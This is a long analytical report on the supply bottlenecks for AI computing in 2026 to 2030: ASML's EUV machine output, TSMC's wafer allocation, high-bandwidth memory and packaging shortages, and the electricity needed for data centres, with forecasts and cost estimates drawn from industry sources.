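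### What ASML plans to build

ASML has raised its production plans repeatedly during 2026. In April it expected to make at least 60 standard machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. In July ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to around 65 and said it was "planning to add 30%" for 2027 and "investigating" another 30% for 2028. On the investor call, executives and analysts translated these percentages into about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

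Press accounts often omit the difference between ASML's statements about capacity in 2027 and in 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported that ASML was preparing to expand by roughly 30% in each year. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) called the 2028 increase planned. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, kept closer to the company's wording, describing the 2027 increase as planned and the 2028 increase as possible.

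If the 2028 increase goes ahead, ASML will pass Patel's forecast of just over 100 machines a year two years early. The effect on the total number of machines in 2030 is smaller, because ASML started from 65 in 2026 rather than 70 and because machines already in fabs make up much of the total. The next table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and fills in the years that nobody has given a figure for.

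| Path | Machines in 2028 | Machines in 2030 | Total in use, 2030 | Ceiling, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 87 | 100 | 705 | 208 |
| ASML stops at 85 a year | 85 | 85 | 680 | 201 |
| ASML reaches 110 in 2028 and stays there | 110 | 110 | 755 | 223 |
| ASML grows 30% every year to 2030 | 110 | 186 | 864 | 255 |

Reaching 110 machines in 2028 and staying at that number would raise the ceiling by only about 7%. Faster machines could matter more. Dassen told investors that 30% more machines in 2027 would mean about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML will ship newer models. Customers are also paying to speed up machines they already own, and ASML's sales of upgrades and servicing reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

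Demand has nevertheless grown faster than planned supply. In July Dassen described 85 machines as a fair balance between what customers wanted and what ASML and its suppliers could deliver. In October Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", Xinhua reported. He also said that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure. Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

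The evidence for a shortage is stronger for 2027 than for 2028. ASML had sold nearly all of its 2027 standard EUV output by July. The evidence for 2028 relies more on customers' forecasts, which Nordqvist points out can still change before delivery. Machines take months to install, and wafers take months more to become chips, so a shortage in 2028 would limit AI computing mainly in 2029, close to Patel's date.

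ASML could respond by adding buildings as well as by working faster. Fouquet said in July that the increases to 85 and 110 would both fit in ASML's existing cleanrooms. In September the company began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, which could support further growth if Zeiss and the other suppliers expand too.

Patel attributes the slow expansion to caution. Chip equipment makers remember earlier busts, and each company in the chain tends to plan for a little less than its customers request. Cost does not explain it. Three and a half machines at $300 million to $400 million each come to about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt they support costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the gigawatt would cost only about 2% more. Patel says ASML has also kept its price increases below the improvement in its machines, though that may be changing. Dassen said in July that the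 company had more freedom to raise prices than before, and Hsiao reported that ASML planned increases despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer.

### TSMC's position in late 2026

The more immediate shortage for AI developers is of finished 3-nanometre wafers. Until the new Tainan fab starts production in 2028, TSMC depends on fabs already under construction, converting 5-nanometre lines and getting more output from its existing equipment.

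By Patel's figures, an illustrative fab making 30,000 3-nanometre wafers a month would need about 12 EUV machines and would supply the 3-nanometre logic for about 6.5 gigawatts a year. Those machines would add nothing without the building and the other equipment, so ASML's expansion can raise TSMC's capacity only as fast as TSMC builds fabs.

TSMC also decides who gets the wafers. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of 3-nanometre output in 2025, and his firm expects Nvidia to have more than 70% by 2027. Nvidia secured its supply by placing large orders early, on terms that did not let it cancel. TSMC is otherwise wary of fast-growing customers. In his account, it would rather give Amazon wafers for Graviton, a general-purpose processor, than for Trainium, its AI chip, because it regards demand for ordinary processors as steadier. An AI company's wafer supply therefore depends on TSMC's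 fear of a bust as well as on competition from other AI companies.

### Ways round the shortage

Shifting capacity from phones has already helped supply AI chips. Apple is moving to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which frees 3-nanometre lines for AI chips but does not reduce demand for EUV machines, because 2-nanometre chips need EUV passes too. Expensive memory may reduce phone sales further. Patel thought in March that little capacity remained to shift, but his own figures imply that there was more, since 20 gigawatts would occupy about 70 of the 250 to 300 EUV machines then in use. But much of the remaining capacity makes memory, processors and other chips that data centres also need, and some of it is committed under long contracts.

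Other foundries can relieve a shortage at TSMC but not one at ASML, since they buy the same machines. Intel is a partial exception. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel's foundry now uses the company's newer High NA machines for some layers of a PC processor that it is shipping to customers, with yields matching those of the standard machines. High NA optics have a numerical aperture of 0.55, so they print features about 1.7 times finer, and chipmakers have reported replacing three EUV masks with one, which would stretch the supply of EUV passes. TSMC has held back from using High NA. An analyst on ASML's July call cited TSMC's view that it is too expensive, and Fouquet replied that the machines would save money once they were more mature. Intel's processor shows that High NA can work in volume production for some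 layers, but it is not an AI accelerator.

Older processes look more promising at first, because DUV machines alone can make 7-nanometre chips. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested to him that bringing back 7-nanometre production might add 50 or 100 gigawatts, if the world has as much capacity for it as for 3-nanometre. He compared Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip that does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with the much newer B100, which does a little over 1,000 trillion. He argued that some of that threefold gain comes from better design, which Nvidia could repeat at 7 nanometres.

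Patel replied that raw arithmetic understates the gap. Newer chips are built for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a comparison at 16 bits leaves out much of their advantage. Large models also run across many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, but only about one between neighbouring chips and about a tenth of one between racks. Fitting more computing on each chip avoids some transfers. When running two Chinese models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper chips, far more than their arithmetic ratings imply.

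That last example partly supports the other side. Patel notes that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process generation, so Nvidia got the twentyfold gain from design and networking, without finer lithography. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements, though Patel says it could not copy them all. He accepts that developers may turn to older processes if they become desperate enough for compute. They would get less computing from each gigawatt and need more power and buildings to compensate. The supply of DUV machines is also limited. ASML expects to ship about 130 of the most advanced type in 2026 and plans a 30% increase for 2027, the same as for EUV. Older processes are best suited to running smaller models, because slow links between chips matter less for them.

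Better design is the most effective of these options because it raises the compute from every wafer while ASML and TSMC expand. Better model design also gets more out of chips that developers already own. Patel says an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, a weaker model, because the newer model uses fewer of its parameters for each token. But recent chip designs use more high-bandwidth memory, which moves some of the shortage to memory makers.

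## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

Designers keep adding memory because an AI chip calculates much faster than it can fetch data. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second but reads only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the chip's balance point:

10^15 / (3.35 × 10^12) = about 300 operations per byte

Faster memory helps only jobs that do fewer than 300 operations on each byte they read, because those jobs leave the arithmetic units idle while data arrives. Above 300, arithmetic is the limit.

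### Why generating text depends on memory

Generating text for one user falls far below that balance point. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte. The model writes one token at a time, and each token requires reading every parameter once, then doing one multiplication and one addition with it. That is two operations per byte. On an H100, each token takes:

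- Reading the parameters: 70 × 10^9 / (3.35 × 10^12) = 21 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 × 10^9 / 10^15 = 0.14 milliseconds

The chip writes about 48 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving many users at once is more efficient because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. With about 150 users, reading the parameters would take as long as doing the calculations, but the chip usually runs out of memory first. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache takes up about 2.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The table shows how many such conversations fit on three Nvidia chips alongside the 70 gigabytes of parameters, and the most text each chip could then generate.

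| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth per second | Conversations | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 3 | 130 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB | 27 | 920 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB | 83 | 2,300 |

The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so its advantage comes entirely from memory. The H100 performs unusually poorly in this comparison because the model nearly fills its memory. If two H100s shared the model and the link between them added no delay, each would generate about 700 tokens a second, and the H200 would still be about 30% faster per GPU.

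Training a model and processing a user's prompt depend less on memory bandwidth. Both handle many tokens at once, so the chip uses each parameter many times each time it loads it from memory. A memory shortage therefore most affects running models for customers and the kinds of training in which the model generates long answers.

### How makers stack HBM and join it to logic

HBM uses the same storage cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Makers thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or more of them on a base die, and connect them with metal-filled holes called through-silicon vias. The speed comes from the number of connections:

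bandwidth = data connections × bits per second on each / 8

A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary server memory module. Each connection carries 8 to 11.7 gigabits a second, the range for Nvidia's Rubin chips, so a stack delivers 2 to 3 terabytes a second. Extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth, because all the layers share the same connections.

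HBM takes far more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM, with HBM* (2026), from a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that HBM will use 22% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. The wafer area per bit, relative to other DRAM, is then

(22 / 9) / (78 / 91) = about 2.9

The same calculation for 2025 gives a ratio of 2.5. In November, TrendForce put the ratio between three and four (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Newer generations of HBM have larger dies, which may explain part of the difference.

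The vias and the wide connection take up space on each die, so fewer dies fit on a wafer. Stacking then wastes some of them, because good dies can be lost when a stack fails. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, only 89% of 12-layer stacks work (0.99^12).

In the original version of CoWoS, TSMC bonds the logic dies and memory stacks to a silicon wafer that contains wiring, cuts the wafer into packages, and mounts each package on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Connecting eight HBM4 stacks takes more than 16,000 data connections in this wiring. The piece of wafer under a large AI chip can cover three times the 26-by-33-millimetre field that a lithography machine prints at once, so a wafer has area for at most 27 of them. A fault during packaging can ruin expensive logic and memory together.

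### Epoch AI's count of components

Epoch AI based the 2025 shares of packaging, HBM and logic on its own estimates of how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had sold or deployed. It derives those estimates from financial filings and analysts' reports. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the parts and chips that went into inventory. It then converted chips into wafers, packages and gigabytes of memory, using estimates of die size, the share of dies that work, and the memory on each chip model.

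To get each share, Epoch AI divided this demand by world supply at the time when 2025's chips were using the component.

| Component | Basis for world supply | Supply period | Supply | Four designers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 3 to 5 nm | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | September 2024 to August 2025 | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| HBM | Market size published by Micron | November 2024 to November 2025 | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
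| CoWoS | Industry estimates of monthly capacity | About the same as HBM | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Many of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI gave each one a range with a most likely value, drew from the ranges at random many times, and reported the median result with a 90% interval.

The annual figure for CoWoS is higher than the 80 to 85% that the four designers took after the packaging shortage eased, partly because it also covers part of the shortage, in late 2024 and early 2025, when they took nearly all of TSMC's output. If the shortage ended in March 2025, weighting each month by its capacity gives about 88%. The inventory adjustment or uncertainty in the estimates could explain the small remaining gap.

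The four designers together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM. Memory grew from roughly half of component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from about 45% to more than 75% over the same two years.

The weakest part of the method is the number of chips, which Epoch AI mostly infers from revenue and average prices. Those inferences are least reliable in quarters when a company sells two generations at once. The study also leaves out stocks held by Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use. Measuring HBM in dollars overstates the share of supply taken by buyers that pay above-average prices. None of these errors is likely to account for the gap between 12% and 90%, but they could affect the comparison of HBM with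 packaging.

### The shortage in late 2026

SK Hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to a Korean-language report by 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. "Sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. The signed contracts, with 14 large customers, cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and require safeguards such as deposits, which make over-ordering costly. The company's profits are stronger evidence of scarcity. Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, as Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

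Most of the price forecasts in the press come from TrendForce. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026) forecast that HBM contract prices would rise by 70 to 140% in 2027. The firm put the increase at 121% in September and 122% in November, which would raise the average from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. At those averages, the price of the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a B300 would rise from about $3,850 to $8,500. Goldman Sachs forecasts an increase of 100 to 160% for the main suppliers, according to a Chinese-language account by 许 (2026), *高盛存储专家会*.

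Part of that rise would be HBM prices catching up with those of ordinary memory. Makers set HBM prices once a year, while TrendForce expects contract prices for server DRAM to rise about 270% during 2026. Since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server memory has earned makers more than a wafer of HBM. HBM buyers therefore have to pay more just to keep makers from moving wafers to other products.

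TrendForce expects HBM revenue to rise more than 230% in 2027. With prices up 122%, that implies about 50% more memory, close to its separate forecast of 50 to 60% growth in HBM bits. It also expects AI chip shipments to rise 54%, so the average chip would have about as much memory as in 2026, which is less than designers had planned.

Sean calculates from TrendForce's figures that capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging will grow about 83% by the end of 2027, while Samsung and SK Hynix's capacity to make through-silicon vias will grow about 42%. Growth rates alone cannot show which is scarcer, and larger packages will use up some of the new packaging capacity. But the comparison gives little reason to expect packaging to become the tighter limit again in 2027.

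Large buyers are committing money years ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases. These sums make it easier to believe the earlier reports that customers offered to fund SK Hynix's production lines. Nvidia has also reportedly asked TSMC to make memory. According to a report in The Information quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, TSMC has begun planning for 3D DRAM, which stacks the storage cells themselves, and could build new fabs or convert an existing plant. TSMC said it does not comment on rumours. Volume production could take years, so the plan would do little to ease the present shortage.

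Phone and PC makers compete for the same wafers. The research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash storage, Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. In the third quarter of 2026, phone shipments fell 22%, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Its December forecast expects further falls:

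| | Phones | PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Change in shipments, 2026 | −14% | −13.9% |
| Change in shipments, 2027 | −12.6% | −11.2% |
| Shipments in 2027 | 953 million | 227 million |
| Price rise in 2027 | 16.5% | 15.7% |

Cheap phones are affected most, since memory makes up more of their cost. IDC expects about 180 million phones under $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Apple's shipments would fall only 2.8%. Falling phone sales free some memory capacity for AI, but the wafer area needed for one bit of phone memory yields only about a third of a bit of HBM.

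### Why new supply comes slowly

Memory makers have often built too much capacity. A new fab takes years to build, so several companies may respond to the same high prices and finish their plants together after demand has weakened. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so its owner has reason to keep producing as prices fall. SK Hynix made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won in 2023, after the pandemic boom in electronics ended. It made 83 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026.

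With that history, the company is speeding up construction of the outer structures of new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju in South Korea, but will open their cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand develops. This shortens the wait for new capacity if orders continue and limits the loss if they stop. Long contracts reduce the risk further. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, describes the old boom-and-bust pattern as giving way for now, while Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, still raises the risk of overcapacity.

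Memory makers are cautious about expanding, but they also lack cleanroom space and face long waits for equipment, including the EUV machines that logic makers want. SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and its first Yongin fab is due to start in 2027. TrendForce expects SK Hynix and Samsung each to add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, with most of Samsung's addition going to HBM. It does not expect new fabs to make a substantial difference until 2028.

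Forecasts for the end of the shortage differ. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise until the first half of 2028, and IDC expects relief in the second half of that year. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, but it benefits when customers believe that and sign long contracts. Ordinary DRAM may show the first signs of relief. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that quarterly price rises will slow from 10–15% at the end of 2026 to 0–5% in the second half of 2027. If memory were still the main limit on AI in 2030, after a full round of new fabs, that would be evidence against the prediction that the lag moves.

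### Chips designed to use less memory

Designers have started to respond as Hughes's theory predicts when suppliers cannot quickly correct a lag. Nvidia planned to give each Rubin Ultra processor 384 gigabytes of memory in 12-layer stacks of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Since the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia has been considering three smaller configurations, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027, Prompting NVIDIA to Lower HBM* (2026). The table assumes eight stacks per processor, with 4 gigabytes on each HBM4E die and 3 on each HBM4 die.

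| Stack | Memory per processor | DRAM dies per processor | Processors per million dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM4E (original plan) | 384 GB | 96 | 10,400 |
| 8-layer HBM4E | 256 GB | 64 | 15,600 |
| 12-layer HBM4 | 288 GB | 96 | 10,400 |
| 8-layer HBM4 | 192 GB | 64 | 15,600 |

Removing layers saves DRAM without reducing bandwidth. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, a processor with eight layers of HBM4E would generate about 11% less text than one with twelve. But the same number of DRAM dies would equip 50% more processors, so total output would rise by about a third. The advantage disappears if parameters take up more than about 150 gigabytes on each processor. Shorter stacks also cost 5 to 10% more per bit, because each still needs a base die.

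SK Hynix's managers gave investors a similar explanation, that customers are choosing shorter stacks to get more of them from a limited supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) also mentions press reports that Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4 and moved partly to eight layers. Scarcity may not be the only motive, since TrendForce says Nvidia cares more about speed than about shipping more processors in this generation, and that 12-layer HBM4E might not be ready in time. But cloud companies are also considering less HBM for their own chips, and Nvidia has halved the ordinary low-power memory on its Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce expects eight-layer HBM4 to outsell the 12-layer version in the second half of 2027.

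Model developers can save memory too. Llama 3 70B shares each set of stored results among eight parts of the model. Without this sharing, the 2.6-gigabyte conversation in the example would take 21 gigabytes. Storing parameters in four bits instead of eight halves the time needed to read them but may reduce accuracy. TrendForce also mentions chips with a model built permanently into the silicon, which would not need to fetch its parameters from HBM. Such a chip could not switch to a new model, a serious drawback for developers who replace theirs every few months.

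Shorter stacks are the most practical of the hardware changes for 2027, but they depend on the supply of other inputs. Using the same memory to equip 50% more processors takes 50% more logic dies and packaging, and running those processors takes nearly 50% more electricity.

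## Electric power

Extra processors help only if there is enough electricity to run them. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that power had become a bigger problem for the company than chips. But Patel and several researchers at Epoch AI think AI companies can get around a power shortage by spending more.

### From servers to power stations

A gigawatt of IT capacity needs more than a gigawatt of generation. Patel adds 20 to 30% for cooling, for converting the current to the voltages that servers use, and for losses on the way. Grid operators also want spare plant for breakdowns and very hot days. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, between New Jersey and Chicago, aims for about 20%. Using the middle of Patel's range:

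1 GW of servers × 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 GW of power stations

Planners also count turbines at only about 90% of their rating, to allow for maintenance. If the reserve does not already cover this, the total is closer to 1.7 gigawatts. The 20 gigawatts of servers that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would therefore need at least 30 gigawatts of new or spare generation. AI chips use only about 40% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

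### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total, and expects them to use 950 in 2030. Its overview, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts growth in 2025 at 17% for all data centres and 50% for those focused on AI. This growth is small compared with the growth in total electricity use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that the world will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours more in 2026 than in 2025, which is more than twice what data centres are expected to add between 2025 and 2030.

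The share is larger in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) bases its forecast on planned shipments of computing equipment, while *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, uses buildings in operation, under construction or announced. The insurer Allianz gives a lower figure in *Thinking fast, building slow*.

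| Forecast | Share of US electricity now | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | About 4.5% | 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | 4–5% | 9–17% |
| Allianz | About 5% | About 9% |

The first two forecasts, one covering equipment and the other buildings, nearly agree, so they give no sign of a large surplus of either by 2030, though both ranges are wide. Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* that data centres will account for more than 40% of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years.

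The IEA's world forecast is hard to reconcile with Patel's. His 20 gigawatts of new servers would use about 150 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 70% of full load. Three years of building at that pace in the United States alone would account for all the growth the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. The IEA says bottlenecks make faster growth less likely, so its forecast already partly assumes that bottlenecks will limit growth, which is the point in dispute.

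### Why power is slow to reach a new site

Ostrovsky (2026) of Epoch AI points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US electricity generation has barely grown in decades because demand has barely grown. A developer that now wants a gigawatt at one site can face several separate delays.

Generating capacity sometimes falls short. In 2025 the US grid operator PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Delivery is nevertheless the larger problem, according to the article, because the United States has electricity that it cannot get to data centres. Building new transmission lines is among the slowest remedies.

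Before connecting a site, the grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations could serve the site during the hour of the year when the grid is most strained. *Power Access for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that these studies assume everything draws power at once, which leads to expensive upgrades and long waits. Developers lengthen the waits by proposing projects they may never build and by asking for larger connections than they need at first.

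The site also needs transformers, and switchgear to isolate faults. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, reports that buyers waited two to two and a half years for transformers before the AI boom and now wait four or five. China is the largest producer of this equipment. Transformers gave alternating current its advantage in the 1880s. They are now a lagging part again, which fits the prediction that solved problems come back.

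Gas turbines are scarce too. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025, and only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, which use their own exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Google's deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 suggest a wait of two to three years. According to Patel's interviewer, Elon Musk said the wait for blades for one turbine ran beyond 2030. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) charted the IEA's estimates of these delays, along with those for memory and packaging, on a scale that ran to six years.

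Developers then need permits, especially for air pollution if they burn gas on site, and local opposition can delay them. Patel thinks companies can avoid much of this difficulty by building in places like rural Texas.

Regulators are trying to shorten the queue. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered regional grid operators to fix or defend their rules for large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). PJM had wanted to cut off large customers during shortages unless they brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, partly because it intruded on the powers of the states (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying new customers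 and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). As in Hughes's account of London, some of the delay comes from the division of authority between governments.

### Chips without powered buildings

Microsoft's Satya Nadella said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, as TechRadar reported. A shell is an empty data centre with power and water already connected, according to Techzine's article *Satya Nadella*.

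Nadella's remark supports a narrower claim than many people have drawn from it. In the longer quotation in Techzine, he said only that a company that cannot build fast enough near power "may" end up with chips in storage, and he did not say how many. He was also describing a shortage of finished buildings close to power, which more generation alone would not have fixed.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed in the same way. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity planned for the year faced delay or cancellation, and blames power equipment. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gave a similar share in July. But a delayed building doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, because its owner may delay the chips or send them elsewhere. The 12 gigawatts is well below the 20 that Patel expected, so the two counts probably cover different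 projects.

Electricity prices give some support to the view that power is the limit. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor who attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame forecasts by PJM, the regional grid operator. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

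CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing. That was a reasonable reading of 2025. In Patel's history of the boom, power and data centres were the limit until chip manufacture became the limit again.

### The cost-share argument

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Patel takes an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour to own and run, and doubles its power price. The cost rises to about $1.50. That implies about ten cents of electricity an hour, which is easy to check. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt, and cooling and losses add 25%:

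1.25 kilowatt-hours × 8 cents = 10 cents

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total cost by about 7%. Some developers were paying $2.40 an hour in rent. At that rate, the owner could pay 88 cents per kilowatt-hour, eleven times the assumed price, before losing money.

The cost of waiting is much higher. A gigawatt of servers rents for about $10 billion a year, so each month of delay loses about $830 million. Patel puts the cost of combined-cycle plant at $1,500 per kilowatt and says alternatives can reach $3,500. Powering a gigawatt of servers on site might take about 1.9 gigawatts of generators, for reasons explained below. At the higher price, those generators would cost $3.8 billion more than at the lower one, which is less than five months' rent. Any company that expects the grid connection to take a year longer should buy the expensive generators.

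Buyers can pay for an input that is a small share of total cost, but suppliers may still be unable to deliver it. EUV machines are also a tiny part of the cost of a gigawatt, yet Patel expects them to become the limit. He argues that power is different because it has more suppliers. He counts more than 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, while ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. Most of the generating equipment is also far simpler than a lithography machine.

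### Generating power on the site

Behind-the-meter power comes from generators at the data centre. Patel expects it to supply about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade. He thinks each of the main types of generator could provide tens of gigawatts.

| Source of power | Makers or scale | Cost of plant | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 3 makers, about 60 GW a year for all customers | $1,500 per kW | Long waits; not well suited to a single site |
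| Smaller turbines, some derived from aircraft engines | Several makers | Up to $3,500 per kW | Use more fuel; air pollution |
| Piston engines, including ship engines | About 10 makers | Up to $3,500 per kW | Air pollution |
| Fuel cells | Bloom Energy, which can expand quickly | Somewhat above combined-cycle | Higher cost |
| Solar panels with batteries | Tens of GW by 2030 | Falling | Batteries run down in a few hours |

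Patel says the cloud company Nebius is already running ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. xAI used gas turbines to start its first Colossus site quickly, but levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose in nearby parts of Memphis after the turbines arrived.

An off-grid data centre cannot rely on other power stations for backup. The IEA estimates that it must build 30 to 70% more gas generation capacity than it draws. A site with 1 gigawatt of servers and a total draw of 1.25 gigawatts would therefore need 1.6 to 2.1 gigawatts of generators.

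AI computing's demand for power can also change unusually fast, because the thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together. In one case from the IEA's research, the load of a block of servers jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far faster than a turbine or diesel generator can respond (New Power, *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*). Batteries can cover the gap, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

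Solar power needs much larger batteries. If panels produce 20% of their rated output on average, the same site needs 6.25 gigawatts of panels. Running for 16 hours without sun would take about 20 gigawatt-hours of storage, and the site would still need another power source during a week of cloud.

The main disagreement is over how much of this equipment will be running by 2030. Patel cites hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas and doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than the grid while turbines are scarce. Kauf puts the US pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts, and IEA satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of them had begun clearing land or building. The research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centres would generate their own power, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of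 US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The satellite evidence supports the IEA's more cautious view for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about 2030 because engines and fuel cells take much less time to install than a large power station.

### Using the grid's spare hours

The grid has enough power stations to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so many of them are idle at other times. A Duke University study, described in CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, estimated how much data-centre demand this spare capacity could meet if data centres used less power at peaks. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 gigawatts if they cut their annual energy use by 0.25%. Long and Lee (2025), in Goldman Sachs's *Bridging the Gap*, give a range of 76 to 126 gigawatts for pauses of a few hours each.

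A cut of 0.25% equals 22 hours a year at zero load, or 44 hours at half load. If a gigawatt of computing is worth $10 billion a year, the lost computing is worth about $25 million, roughly as much as a one-day delay in opening the site. Patel's estimate is larger, at 200 gigawatts, or 20% of a grid of about a terawatt, but it relies on new batteries and rarely used power stations to cover the peaks.

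These estimates are for whole grids, and a particular site may still lack a power line or a transformer. Grid demand also peaks when data centres' customers want service. Hyperdimensional's *Out of thin air* accepts that AI products might become slower and less reliable on hot days. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be cutting their power use at peak times if it were easy.

Rules are beginning to reward flexible power use. CSIS had complained that no framework paid large customers to cut their use when power was scarce. FERC has since approved a service on the SPP grid, in the central United States, that connects large customers without guaranteeing them transmission at all times, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects flexible customers to get power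 sooner. Such service can connect customers earlier, but it is too new for anyone to know how many gigawatts operators will free up.

### The United States and China

China connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. The 25 gigawatts that new American servers would draw in 2026, by Patel's estimate, equal nearly 60% of the capacity the United States added in 2024, but only 6% of what China added. Comparing total capacity somewhat overstates China's advantage, because 83% of its new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. But China also added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas plants, more than the US total from all sources.

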